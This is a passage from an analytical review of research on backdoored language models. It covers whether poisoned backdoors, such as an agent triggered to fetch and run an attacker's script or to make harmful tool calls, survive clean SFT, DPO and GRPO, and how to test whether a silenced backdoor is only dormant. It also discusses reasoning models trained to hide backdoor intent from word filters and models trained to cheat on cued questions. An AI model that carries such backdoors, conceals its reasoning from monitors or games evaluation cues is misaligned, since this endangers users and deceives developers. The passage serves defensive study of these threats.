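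### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues trained poisoned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload command fetches and runs a script from the attacker's server.

The team tested two triggers. One is a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is any file path that contains a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's own request without the attacker planting it. Each test used about 1,000 prompts whose topics and file paths were not in the poisoned data.

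Before SFT the backdoor was hard to see, because the base models had not yet learned the conversation format. The 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger had an average Pass@32 of 30.2% before SFT, with its three training runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after clean SFT and was 92.7% after GRPO. With the rare string as the trigger, the average was 13.1% after SFT and 10.5% after GRPO. Clean SFT therefore made the backdoor easier to see, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it also removed part of the backdoor.

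Attack success rose with model size. After GRPO, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. For the rare-string trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Most of this difference already existed after SFT, so it mainly reflects how well each model learned the backdoor in pretraining or carried it into the new format.

The controls are good. Models trained without poison never issued the command, with or without the trigger. Replacing the rare string with a harmless identifier in the same prompts almost eliminated the payload. File paths that had appeared in the poison worked no better than new ones (92.2% against 92.0% after SFT), so the largest model had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. The poisoned models also performed the intended task about as well as the clean ones. At the largest size, the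 poisoned model got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

### Poison that states a rule and poison that demonstrates it

These results all come from poisoned documents that look like ordinary technical writing and mention in passing the rule that the trigger calls for the payload. Hu's team also tried poison that demonstrates the behavior through sample conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done for gibberish. Demonstrations worked far less well, with Pass@32 at 3.2% for the file-path trigger and 0.0% for the rare string in the largest model after GRPO.

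Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which training on clean conversations can easily overwrite. On this account, a stated rule teaches something more like a belief, which learning to use a terminal does not contradict.

The results by stage neither confirm nor rule this out. With demonstrations, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger was already only 3.3% after SFT and barely changed after DPO (3.8%) or GRPO (3.2%), so if clean training overwrote the demonstrations, it did so during SFT. But the behavior may never have carried over to the finished models' conversation format, which the team left out of the 32 formats it used in the poison. Zhang's demonstrations did not match the final format either, and the gibberish backdoor still worked, but gibberish is a much easier payload than an exact command. Repeating the experiment with demonstrations in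 the matching format would help separate the two explanations.

With less poison, the backdoor became very weak. When 2,500 documents were poisoned, or 0.0005% of the data instead of 0.1%, the largest model's Pass@32 for the rare string was 0.6% after SFT, 0.3% after DPO and 1.4% after GRPO. That is roughly six, three and 14 prompts out of 1,000 in a single training run, which is too few to say that GRPO strengthened the backdoor. With 250 documents, the payload did not appear in any of five runs. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to insert a gibberish backdoor, but their documents were about eight times as long.

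### What Pass@32 hides

If the payload were equally likely in response to every prompt, and responses were independent, a Pass@32 of 92.7% would mean that the payload appears in about 8% of responses, and a Pass@32 of 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. Hu and colleagues measured much higher rates, 50.9% and 1.8%.

These estimates are too low because the payload appears often on some prompts and never on others, where extra samples add nothing. For the rare string, dividing 1.8% by 10.5% gives an average rate of about 17% on the prompts where the payload appeared at all. A cooking assistant with a backdoor like this would ever rhyme on only about one in ten harpsichord questions, and would do so in about one in six of its replies to those questions.

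A high Pass@32 can also hide how much training has weakened a backdoor. If clean training cut the backdoor's rate per response from 50% to 10% on every prompt, Pass@32 would fall only from nearly 100% to about 97%. The paper's appendix gives the rates per response. The table shows both measures for poison that states a rule, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Pass@32 after SFT | after DPO | after GRPO | Per response after SFT | after DPO | after GRPO |
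|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
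| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

DPO barely changed the rate per response. It never moved the rate by more than half a percentage point, and some of the changes were increases.

GRPO lowered the rate in five of the six rows. The rate fell by about a fifth for the rare string in the largest model and for the file path in the middle one, and by about half for the rare string in the middle model. In the remaining row, the strongest backdoor fired slightly more often after GRPO. These changes are probably more than noise, at least in the three rows with the highest rates, where the lowest and highest rates across the three training runs moved in the same direction as the average.

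The backdoors survived, but GRPO noticeably changed them at the smaller sizes, whereas Hu and colleagues describe them as "essentially unchanged" by DPO.

Two runs in the paper suggest that a larger model also retains a backdoor better. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string triggered the payload in 4.79% of responses after DPO and 3.96% after GRPO, a relative drop of 17%. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the rate from 5.16% to 2.24%, a relative drop of 57%. The starting rates were nearly the same, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the two models also differed in how much text and poison they had seen, and there is only one run of each.

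GRPO disturbed the backdoors more than DPO did, the opposite of what the studies of forgetting suggested. The most likely reasons are the learning rate and the training data, rather than the algorithms themselves. Hu's team ran GRPO at 20 times the learning rate of DPO and trained it on terminal tasks, while the DPO pairs were about safety. The test prompts for the rare string are terminal tasks with the trigger added, so they are much closer to the GRPO data than to the DPO pairs.

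### How much training the backdoor survived

The DPO stage was of ordinary size. It made three passes over 9,369 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 220 steps, at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$. Counting repeats, it used about 28,000 pairs, more than Sheshadri and colleagues used. The SFT stage before it ran for about 11,200 steps at 40 times the learning rate.

The paper does not state the number of GRPO steps, but its settings imply about 62. The team went through 200 tasks ten times, in batches of 32. The model sampled 16 responses to a task each time, so it learned from about 32,000 responses. The optimizer went over each batch four times, for about 250 weight updates. This training greatly improved the models' accuracy on terminal commands, so the backdoors did not survive merely because the training had little effect.

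The run was still small by developers' standards. Reflection's four-week run produced about 3,000 times as many responses. Although this was reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, it hardly trained reasoning, because each task called for a single command in a single turn.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair for poisoned reasoning models

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, used a setup closer to how developers train coding agents today. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which reason in writing and then work through a task over many steps. Their attacker takes an open model, inserts a backdoor by SFT and publishes the result as an improved coding model. The trigger is in something the agent reads while working, such as a file name. The payload is a harmful tool call, which the software around the model (the harness) executes directly.

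In this study, reinforcement learning is part of the attack. Poisoned SFT made the models worse at coding, and a worse model attracts few users. The team therefore tried to restore performance by running GRPO on 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks, with a reward for passing automatic tests. They then measured the ASR on five public code repositories not used in training, counting the runs in which the agent encountered the trigger.

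| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Before poisoning | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion | After poisoned SFT | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | 6 steps of GRPO | 27.4% | 39.6% | 95.5% |
| 4 billion | 12 steps of GRPO | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Before poisoning | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion | After poisoned SFT | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
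| 9 billion | 12 steps of GRPO | 34.9% | 48.6% | 82.2% |
| 9 billion | 22 steps of GRPO | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The attack success rate changed by only one or two points in each model, which could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on fewer than 100 runs. In another test in the paper, the rate was 91.0% for a 9-billion-parameter model with the same amount of poisoned data and the same kind of payload.

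Syros and colleagues write that GRPO recovered "most or all" of the lost performance. This is true of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, which ended above its original score on one benchmark and two points below it on the other. It is true of the larger model only if one excludes the runs that hit the time limit. With every run counted, that model's scores after 22 steps were almost the same as after poisoned SFT. The smaller model's result is therefore more informative, because its backdoor kept firing even though GRPO had clearly changed how the model worked. The backdoor also survived in the larger model, but GRPO had little effect on the rest of that model's behavior.

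Neither result strictly tests clean training, because the people who inserted the backdoor also chose the tasks, the reward and the stopping point. They don't seem to have used that control to protect the backdoor. The paper mentions that the reward could be shaped to tune the backdoor, but it reports no run that did this, and the coding tasks didn't include the trigger. Training also ran without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the model close to its poisoned starting point. A real attacker, however, could keep the checkpoint with the best combination of coding skill and ASR, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't do.

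The larger problem is that the training was short. Each step used eight tasks with eight attempts at each, so 12 steps come to 768 attempts and 22 steps to 1,408. The learning rate was also a twentieth of the one in Hu's GRPO stage. An attacker who wants to repair a model can stop after that much training, but a company that downloads the model to build its own product might train it for much longer.

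The change of harness may also have helped the backdoor survive. The poisoned examples and the main tests both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the reinforcement learning used a simpler harness called Terminus2. The backdoor was weaker in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where the ASR was only 37.3% for the smaller model and 63.0% for the larger. Training in one harness may likewise have less effect on the model's behavior in another. Running the same GRPO in Claude Code would be a harder test.

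### The role of written reasoning

The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* contain two short passages of reasoning, one where the model notes the trigger before issuing the payload and one where it notes that it has issued the payload. Removing only these passages nearly eliminated the backdoor. On the new repositories, the attack success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% in the larger.

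On tasks similar to the training data, the smaller model's ASR fell from 85.9% to 1.6%, while the larger model's fell only from 93.8% to 60.9%. The larger model had evidently learned to output the payload without reasoning about it, but only on tasks like those it was trained on.

The reason the passages matter so much is uncertain. The team thinks reasoning drives the backdoor in these models. A slightly different possibility is that the edited examples are hard to learn from, because they show a model thinking about the user's task and then doing something unrelated, whereas its earlier training taught it to act on its reasoning.

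The team compared the two versions before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how reasoning affects the insertion of a backdoor, not whether it helps the backdoor survive. Earlier evidence on survival is divided. *Sleeper Agents* found that reasoning helped in large models, even when it had been removed from the training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found the opposite for models trained with the reasoning removed.

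A reasoning model can also carry a backdoor without revealing it in its output. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to leak data when the system date reaches a certain year. Their reward dropped to zero if the reasoning or the reply contained giveaway words such as "malicious", and the payload still appeared on 99.6% of triggered prompts. This is consistent with *Kerkoporta*, because the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, and Syros's larger model could also manage without the passages on familiar prompts. A list of forbidden words would also miss reasoning that mentions the date without using any of those words.

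Poisoning a model's reasoning does not always change its final answer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning that switched partway through to a different problem. The question and final answer in each example stayed correct. With the most poison they tried, the model's reasoning switched problems in about 64% of tests, but its final answer followed the switch in only 14%. Sometimes the model detected the mistake and returned to the original problem. At other times it dropped the poisoned reasoning when it began writing the answer. The low figure is less surprising given that every training example ended with the correct answer.

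Foerster and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning after inserting their backdoor, but doing so would be an interesting test because the trigger, a type of mathematics problem, could easily appear in the training tasks. GRPO would then penalize the backdoor's detour whenever it led to a wrong answer. If the model recovered in time to answer correctly, the response would receive full reward and the detour could persist.

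An ordinary backdoor's trigger does not appear in the reinforcement learning prompts, so what matters is whether the model ever produces it unprompted. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two backdoored models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to reason about whether they had a backdoor and to guess the trigger. One model had a jailbreak backdoor and the other wrote insecure code. The team scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), and kept the best of many guesses. Both models scored zero. Further fine-tuning the models to infer the prompt from a bad response raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

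The models learned to name their triggers only when the team added GRPO with a reward designed for this. A guess received a higher reward if it made the model comply when attached to harmful requests, and also if it was short. The ability then appeared quite suddenly, within a few steps. This training targeted the backdoor directly and was designed by people who already knew the payload, so it is weak evidence about what a reward for solving mathematics problems would do to a backdoor.

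The zero scores help explain why rewarding correct answers doesn't remove a backdoor. A model can react reliably to a trigger yet be unable to produce it. In Syros's models, the reasoning that leads to the payload is therefore unlikely to appear during training on tasks without the trigger. Larger models may differ, since *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that reversed examples worked in earlier research with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, although on simpler backdoors.

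### Backdoors that reinforcement learning itself inserts

Some papers that report high attack success after GRPO don't test whether a backdoor survives, because the reinforcement learning itself creates or sharpens the backdoor. In *Sleeper Cell*, any response to a triggered prompt that left out the payload received zero reward, so GRPO should have made the payload more frequent. It appeared on 98.1% of triggered prompts after SFT and 99.6% after GRPO.

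Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, inserted a jailbreak backdoor by mixing 200 poisoned prompts into 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary tasks in mathematics, science or coding. They did not change the program that checks the answers. The poisoned prompts tied a checkable question to a harmful request so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Models trained only on the ordinary tasks stayed within about three percentage points of their starting rates.

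Guo and colleagues also trained on the poisoned prompts alone, which provides indirect evidence about survival. Adding the thousands of clean tasks did not dilute the backdoor, and in 14 of 15 comparisons the ASR was slightly higher with them than without. But the poisoned prompts were present throughout training, so they could have reversed any weakening caused by the clean tasks. The study lacks a simple follow-up experiment that continues GRPO on the finished models with clean tasks alone.

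### Longer runs, larger models and payloads that vary

No one has yet tested a backdoor whose payload earns no reward in a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Lai and colleagues trained for up to 600 steps, but their payload earned reward. Among the tests where the payload earned none, Hu's was the longest, at about 62 steps, and Syros's used the largest model, with 9 billion parameters.

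The length of training could matter a lot for the weaker backdoors. In Hu's largest model, 62 steps of GRPO cut the rate for the rare string from 2.3% to 1.8%. If every further 62 steps removed the same share, a run ten times as long would leave about 0.2%. This extrapolation is crude, and the decline may well level off. As a model masters its tasks, more of its groups of responses pass in full and stop affecting the weights, though developers keep adding harder tasks to prevent this. The rate for the file-path trigger in the same model did not decline.

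Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success kept rising with model size. They tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is a narrow basis for that prediction, although *Sleeper Agents* found a similar trend in much larger models under different training. Of Syros's two models, the 9-billion-parameter one was no easier to backdoor than the smaller one, and GRPO weakened its backdoor at least as much. Hu's team also left out the stage of training on higher-quality text that developers often add between pretraining and SFT, as in Olmo 3.

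The payloads in both studies are fixed commands that the model only has to reproduce. Hu and colleagues consider malicious code more worrying, because an agent would write a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. *Sleeper Agents* tested an insecure-code backdoor of this kind, but against harmlessness training rather than training to pass tests. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could affect such a payload more than it affects a fixed command, because writing flawed programs draws on the same skills that the training changes. This would not necessarily weaken the payload. Even if the trigger appeared in the tasks, a program with a hidden flaw could still pass every test, so the reward would not discourage such flaws.

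## Whether a backdoor that stops firing has been removed

A backdoor that stops firing after clean training may be gone from the model's weights, or it may be dormant, meaning that it rarely or never fires but returns easily under further training. The difference matters to a developer who measures an attack success rate of zero and releases the model, because other people may then fine-tune it. Some silenced backdoors have returned during training on harmless data, so some backdoors do go dormant. For the jailbreak backdoor that clean DPO silenced, the evidence for dormancy is weaker than it looks, and one experiment is evidence against it.

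### Testing for dormancy

A developer can test whether a backdoor is dormant by training the model further, on either unrelated data or a little of the original poisoned data, and then measuring the attack success rate again.

Suppose clean training has stopped the cooking assistant from rhyming about harpsichords, and its owners then train it to write invoices, using data that contains no harpsichords or verse. If the rhyming returns, the backdoor must still have been in the weights, because the model could not have learned it from the invoices. Continued absence of the rhyming would be weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, since training on some other dataset might revive it.

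Retraining on the original data is more sensitive, but it needs a control. Twenty rhyming answers might revive an old backdoor, or they might teach a new one to an assistant that never rhymed. Let $A(n)$ be the ASR of the silenced model after it trains on $n$ poisoned examples, and $A_0(n)$ the ASR of a model with the same history except for the original poison. The quantity of interest is

$$D(n) = A(n) - A_0(n).$$

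If $D(n)$ is positive, the first insertion left something in the model that makes the backdoor easier to relearn. Both models approach 100% with enough poison, so a difference can appear only when $n$ is small.

Researchers often leave out the control, a model that was never backdoored. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies this test to a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. After defenses that prune the network, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. After the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, the ASR rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that pruning suppresses a backdoor without removing it. But every model in the comparison had once been backdoored. Sanderson and colleagues inserted a strong backdoor with only 90 examples, so a clean model might also learn one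 from 50.

### Poison in two stages

Sanderson and colleagues base their own case for dormancy on models they poisoned twice with the same trigger. They poisoned the SFT data as before, and in the DPO data they added the trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO | ASR after DPO |
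|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The paper compares attacks with the same total poisoning percentage, 1.5%, but the SFT and DPO datasets differ in size. In SFT, 0.5% is about 22 examples, while 1% of the DPO data is about 425 pairs. The attack on both stages therefore used about 450 poisoned examples, and the attack on DPO alone used about 640. The attack on both stages worked better despite using fewer poisoned examples, and its ASR rose faster during training.

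The SFT poison clearly helped, but this does not show that a silenced backdoor was reactivated, because clean DPO had never silenced this one. The DPO data included poisoned pairs from the start, when the backdoor from SFT was still active, and those pairs may have kept it active while the clean pairs worked against it. In that case, the SFT poison would have helped by giving the DPO poison an active backdoor to maintain, rather than by leaving a trace that survives clean training.

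A three-stage experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing removal. The team poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on preference data that was 5% poisoned. In both Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the poisoned PPO largely failed to restore the backdoor. But when PPO directly followed poisoned SFT, the same share of poisoned preferences produced a working backdoor in the larger models. For Llama, 0.5% poison in SFT was enough. Clean DPO had therefore removed something that the poisoned PPO depended on, which is hard to reconcile with Sanderson and colleagues' general description of the backdoor as merely deactivated.

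This doesn't prove removal either, because PPO is a poor way to revive a rare behavior. If clean DPO had reduced compliance to one response in a thousand, PPO would have had very little to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a few of the original examples would be a more sensitive test, because it shows the model the payload directly. The test would have to start after clean DPO and include a second model, trained without the SFT poison, as a control.

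There is one hint that a trace of the backdoor survives. In another experiment, the team gave Llama-3 8B one trigger during SFT and a different one during DPO, with 1% poison in each stage. A clean reward model then scored the answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The SFT trigger still lowered the score slightly, although the poisoned DPO pairs contained only the other trigger. But those pairs may have taught the model to comply slightly more often whenever an odd sentence follows a request. Without a model poisoned only during DPO, we can't tell which explanation is right.

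### Backdoors that returned during clean training

The clearest cases of dormancy come from the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, which compared training on ordinary helpful answers with training on answers in a pirate's voice. The team inserted the backdoors by full fine-tuning, and each had an initial ASR of 100%. The later training mostly used LoRA adapters. The table shows the results for the five models. "Distilled" means the same as in the 2024 experiments, and Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

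| Model | Insertion | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly silenced | Silenced |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still firing | Silenced |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still firing | Silenced |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still firing | Mostly silenced |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still firing | Still firing |

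Because the backdoor returned once the pirate models learned to talk normally again, the team concluded that pirate training had only suppressed it.

Training the pirate-voiced model to talk normally may not be a test with unrelated data, because it reverses the previous step and might just return the weights to where they were when the backdoor was active. The team's results partly answer this objection, because the backdoor returned even when they had trained all the weights to produce the pirate voice and used only a LoRA adapter to undo it. An adapter can't exactly cancel a change to all the weights, although it might cancel the part that suppressed the payload. The team expected that ordinary capabilities training would not revive the backdoor, but they did not test this.

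Some backdoors returned without any change in the training data. For each backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model, the team took checkpoints from different stages of insertion and trained them on ordinary helpful answers. In several runs, the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this began. The payload also returned at moderate learning rates, but did so much less often when the training used pirate answers. The team could not explain these returns or predict when they would happen.

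A single ASR measurement can therefore be misleading even for the data the developer is using. Someone who stopped training at the low point would report that the backdoor was gone. Experiments on DPO and GRPO that measure the ASR only at the end of each stage have the same problem.

The learning rate made a large difference too. Pirate training stopped the 70-billion-parameter backdoors from firing in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but took more than ten times as long at $1 \times 10^{-4}$. Hu and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO, but they trained all the weights, which usually calls for a lower rate than training an adapter, so their rate is not directly comparable with the other two. Still, a backdoor that survives training at a low learning rate might not survive training on the same data at a higher one.

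### How the method of insertion matters

In a follow-up, the same team tested 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama 8B, to see what makes them resist training on unrelated data. Backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning were more durable than those inserted with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the rank of the LoRA adapters (the size of the added matrices) increased. When backdoors were inserted with the more durable method, pirate training reduced the payload rate by only about 25% on average by the time it had lowered the model's mathematics score by 10%.

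Experiments that insert a backdoor with an adapter may therefore overstate how easily clean training removes it. The use of an adapter can't explain why clean DPO stopped the backdoor from firing in Sanderson's models, since that team used full fine-tuning for SFT.

The follow-up also weakens two conclusions from 2024. In its experiments, distilled reasoning made the backdoors less robust, and model size mattered little. Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones kept their backdoors slightly better at one learning rate and no better at a higher one. This part of the study covered only two backdoors and used SFT, so size could still matter for reinforcement learning.

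In all such tests, later training may erase whatever a model learned most recently, which would make a new backdoor look more fragile than one from pretraining. The team checked this by training Llama 8B on the answers to a knowledge test and then on pirate answers, and the model forgot very little. As the team pointed out, though, memorized answers may be easier to keep than a conditional behavior.

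In a discussion of the follow-up, one of its authors guessed that on-policy training, or training with sparse feedback such as reinforcement learning, would be much worse than SFT at removing backdoors. The team had not tried either. The guess fits research on forgetting, in which GRPO affected other abilities less than SFT did. If the guess is right, backdoors should more often stay active through GRPO than become dormant.

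### Suppression by a developer who knows the cue

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how long suppression lasts when a developer knows exactly what to suppress. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong answer when the prompt contained a cue pointing to it, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a fragment of grading code. To remove the habit, they used 1,000 questions with such cues. SFT trained the model on honest reasoning and the right answer, and GRPO rewarded the right answer and penalized the one the cue pointed to. Unlike the usual clean training, this training included the trigger in every prompt.

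They then trained the models on 6,000 examples of mathematical and coding reasoning unrelated to the cues. The exploit rate is how often the model switches to the planted answer when the cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without a cue. The rates after suppression are averages over three runs.

| Model | Untouched | Trained to cheat | Method | After suppression | After unrelated training |
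|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 70.3% | SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 70.3% | GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | SFT | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | GRPO | 74.8% | 5.2% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate nearly doubled, to 11 or 12%, after training unrelated to cheating. The untouched model already followed the cue 26.1% of the time, so the extra training may have partly restored this original tendency rather than revived a dormant backdoor. Putting the untouched model through the same suppression and the same reasoning examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

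GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, where the exploit rate stayed at 74.8% and accuracy on questions without a cue fell to 25.1%. He et al. attribute the failure to a lack of contrast, because all four responses to a prompt often followed the cue. One pass of SFT beforehand gave GRPO some honest answers to reward. The exploit rate then fell to 1.3%, though accuracy on questions without a cue remained lower than with SFT alone.

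After GRPO had failed, SFT on the 6,000 unrelated examples cut the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% (last row of the table), about as low as in the model that had gone through targeted SFT. The low final rates on Qwen are therefore weak evidence about how durable the targeted suppression was, since unrelated SFT may have been enough. However, GRPO had badly damaged this model, so the original cheating model might have responded differently.

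He and colleagues also developed a version of GRPO called PEARL, which starts some responses partway through a cheating answer so that the model learns to recover. On GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the exploit rate to 2.0%, and the rate rose only to 4.1% after the unrelated training. When the team retrained the models on 2,000 of the original cheating examples, the rate reached 21.8% for the PEARL model, compared with 35.5% for the SFT model and 36.3% for the GRPO model. This is consistent with Sheshadri's experiments, where latent adversarial training worked against jailbreak backdoors. Both methods require the developer to know what the bad behavior looks like.

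An earlier version of the paper, He, Jiang and colleagues' *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, includes a proper control for a related behavior. The team made GPT-OSS-20B broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, suppressed the misalignment with SFT on safe answers, and then fine-tuned the model on insecure code again. They used the same code to fine-tune a model that had never been misaligned. After 500 examples, 9.6% of the suppressed model's answers were misaligned, compared with 2.5% of the other model's. After 2,000 examples, the figures were 7.4% and 16.3%. $D(n)$, the measure above, was positive at first and then negative, because the suppressed model relearned faster at the start but was harder to misalign in the long run. These figures come from single runs, and the behavior has no trigger, but they show that testing with only one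 amount of poisoned data can be misleading.

### Silencing one backdoor by training against another

Training against a known misbehavior can also suppress a backdoor that the training doesn't target. In an appendix to the earlier version, He and colleagues describe a model with both the cheating habit and a copy of the year-triggered code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoor's payload appeared 100% of the time before suppression. Training on the cheating cues alone reduced this to 86.0% with SFT and to 41.5% with GRPO after a short SFT stage. The untouched model's rate was 45.5%, so GRPO had removed the backdoor's entire visible effect.

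For the year-triggered backdoor, this was clean training with a checkable reward, and GRPO suppressed it far better than SFT did. That contradicts the Llama team's guess and differs from the results of Hu's and Syros's teams, whose backdoors survived GRPO. A likely reason is that the reward penalized the model for letting a planted cue change its answer, and the model could have learned to ignore the year as well. Ordinary coding or mathematics tasks don't include this penalty. The effect also depended on how much of the model the team trained. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, GRPO left the second payload at 89.5%. The team measured the reported rates immediately after suppression, so the backdoor could have been dormant.

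Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, turned a similar effect into a defense. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent with a backdoor unknown to the defender. The defender inserts a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. Inserting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments, meaning that the original payload appeared in at most 5% of tests. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. When the model had up to four hidden backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

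In some of the other experiments, the original trigger set off the new payload instead of the original one. In the cooking assistant example, the word "harpsichord" would now make the model answer in French instead of in rhyme. Huang and colleagues call this rerouting. A test that looks only for the original payload would give an ASR of zero, even though the model still reacts to the trigger. The incoherent responses of Zhang's jailbreak models may be a similar case.

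The team could detect rerouting because their training examples made the agent announce that it had recognized a trigger before acting, which let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action. In three models that they trained to acknowledge the known trigger and decline, the action disappeared while recognition stayed at 100%. This is unsurprising, since the models were trained to do exactly that, but it shows that a model can stop taking the harmful action while still detecting the trigger.

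Huang and colleagues also examined one model after the defense, using a method that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model toward. On prompts with the original trigger, an address range, words for the normal response dominated the final layers, but words related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some layers. They interpret these as traces of trigger awareness. That may be too strong, because before the defense such words were also prominent when the address was harmless, so they could reflect a habit of checking addresses. The comparison also covers just one model, and a trace inside a model doesn't show that the backdoor would be easy to revive. Retraining that model and a clean model on a few of the original backdoor examples would test this directly.

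### Misbehavior that needs a different cue

A model can also pass a test because the test lacks the cue that triggers the bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* tests common fixes for models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on such code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

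That is still very low, about 10 answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, and three training runs). The original GPT-4o gave none, so the harmless conversations had not removed all of the behaviour, but they had removed most of it even when the cue was present.

Mixing the harmless conversations with the insecure code left far more misaligned behavior than training on them afterwards. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions but to 22.3% of questions with the coding cue. The mixture contains good behavior in one context and bad behavior in another, much like the examples that were deliberately paired in Zhan's experiments. A developer who dilutes bad data with good data could therefore create a backdoor by accident. Training on the good data afterwards appears safer, although the two experiments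 also used different amounts of data.

Another common fix, inoculation prompting, trains the model on the bad data with an added instruction to behave badly. The model then tends to behave well when the instruction is absent. But *Conditional misalignment* reports that similar instructions, including harmless ones and some to do the opposite, can bring the bad behavior back. Training on the model's own responses narrowed the range of cues that triggered this behavior in GPT-4.1 but did not help with Qwen3-32B.

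These models learned their cues by accident, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that someone inserted with a precise trigger. But they do suggest that researchers could easily extend survival tests by trying variations on the trigger as well as the exact one after clean training, and by recording any unusual response instead of only the original payload.
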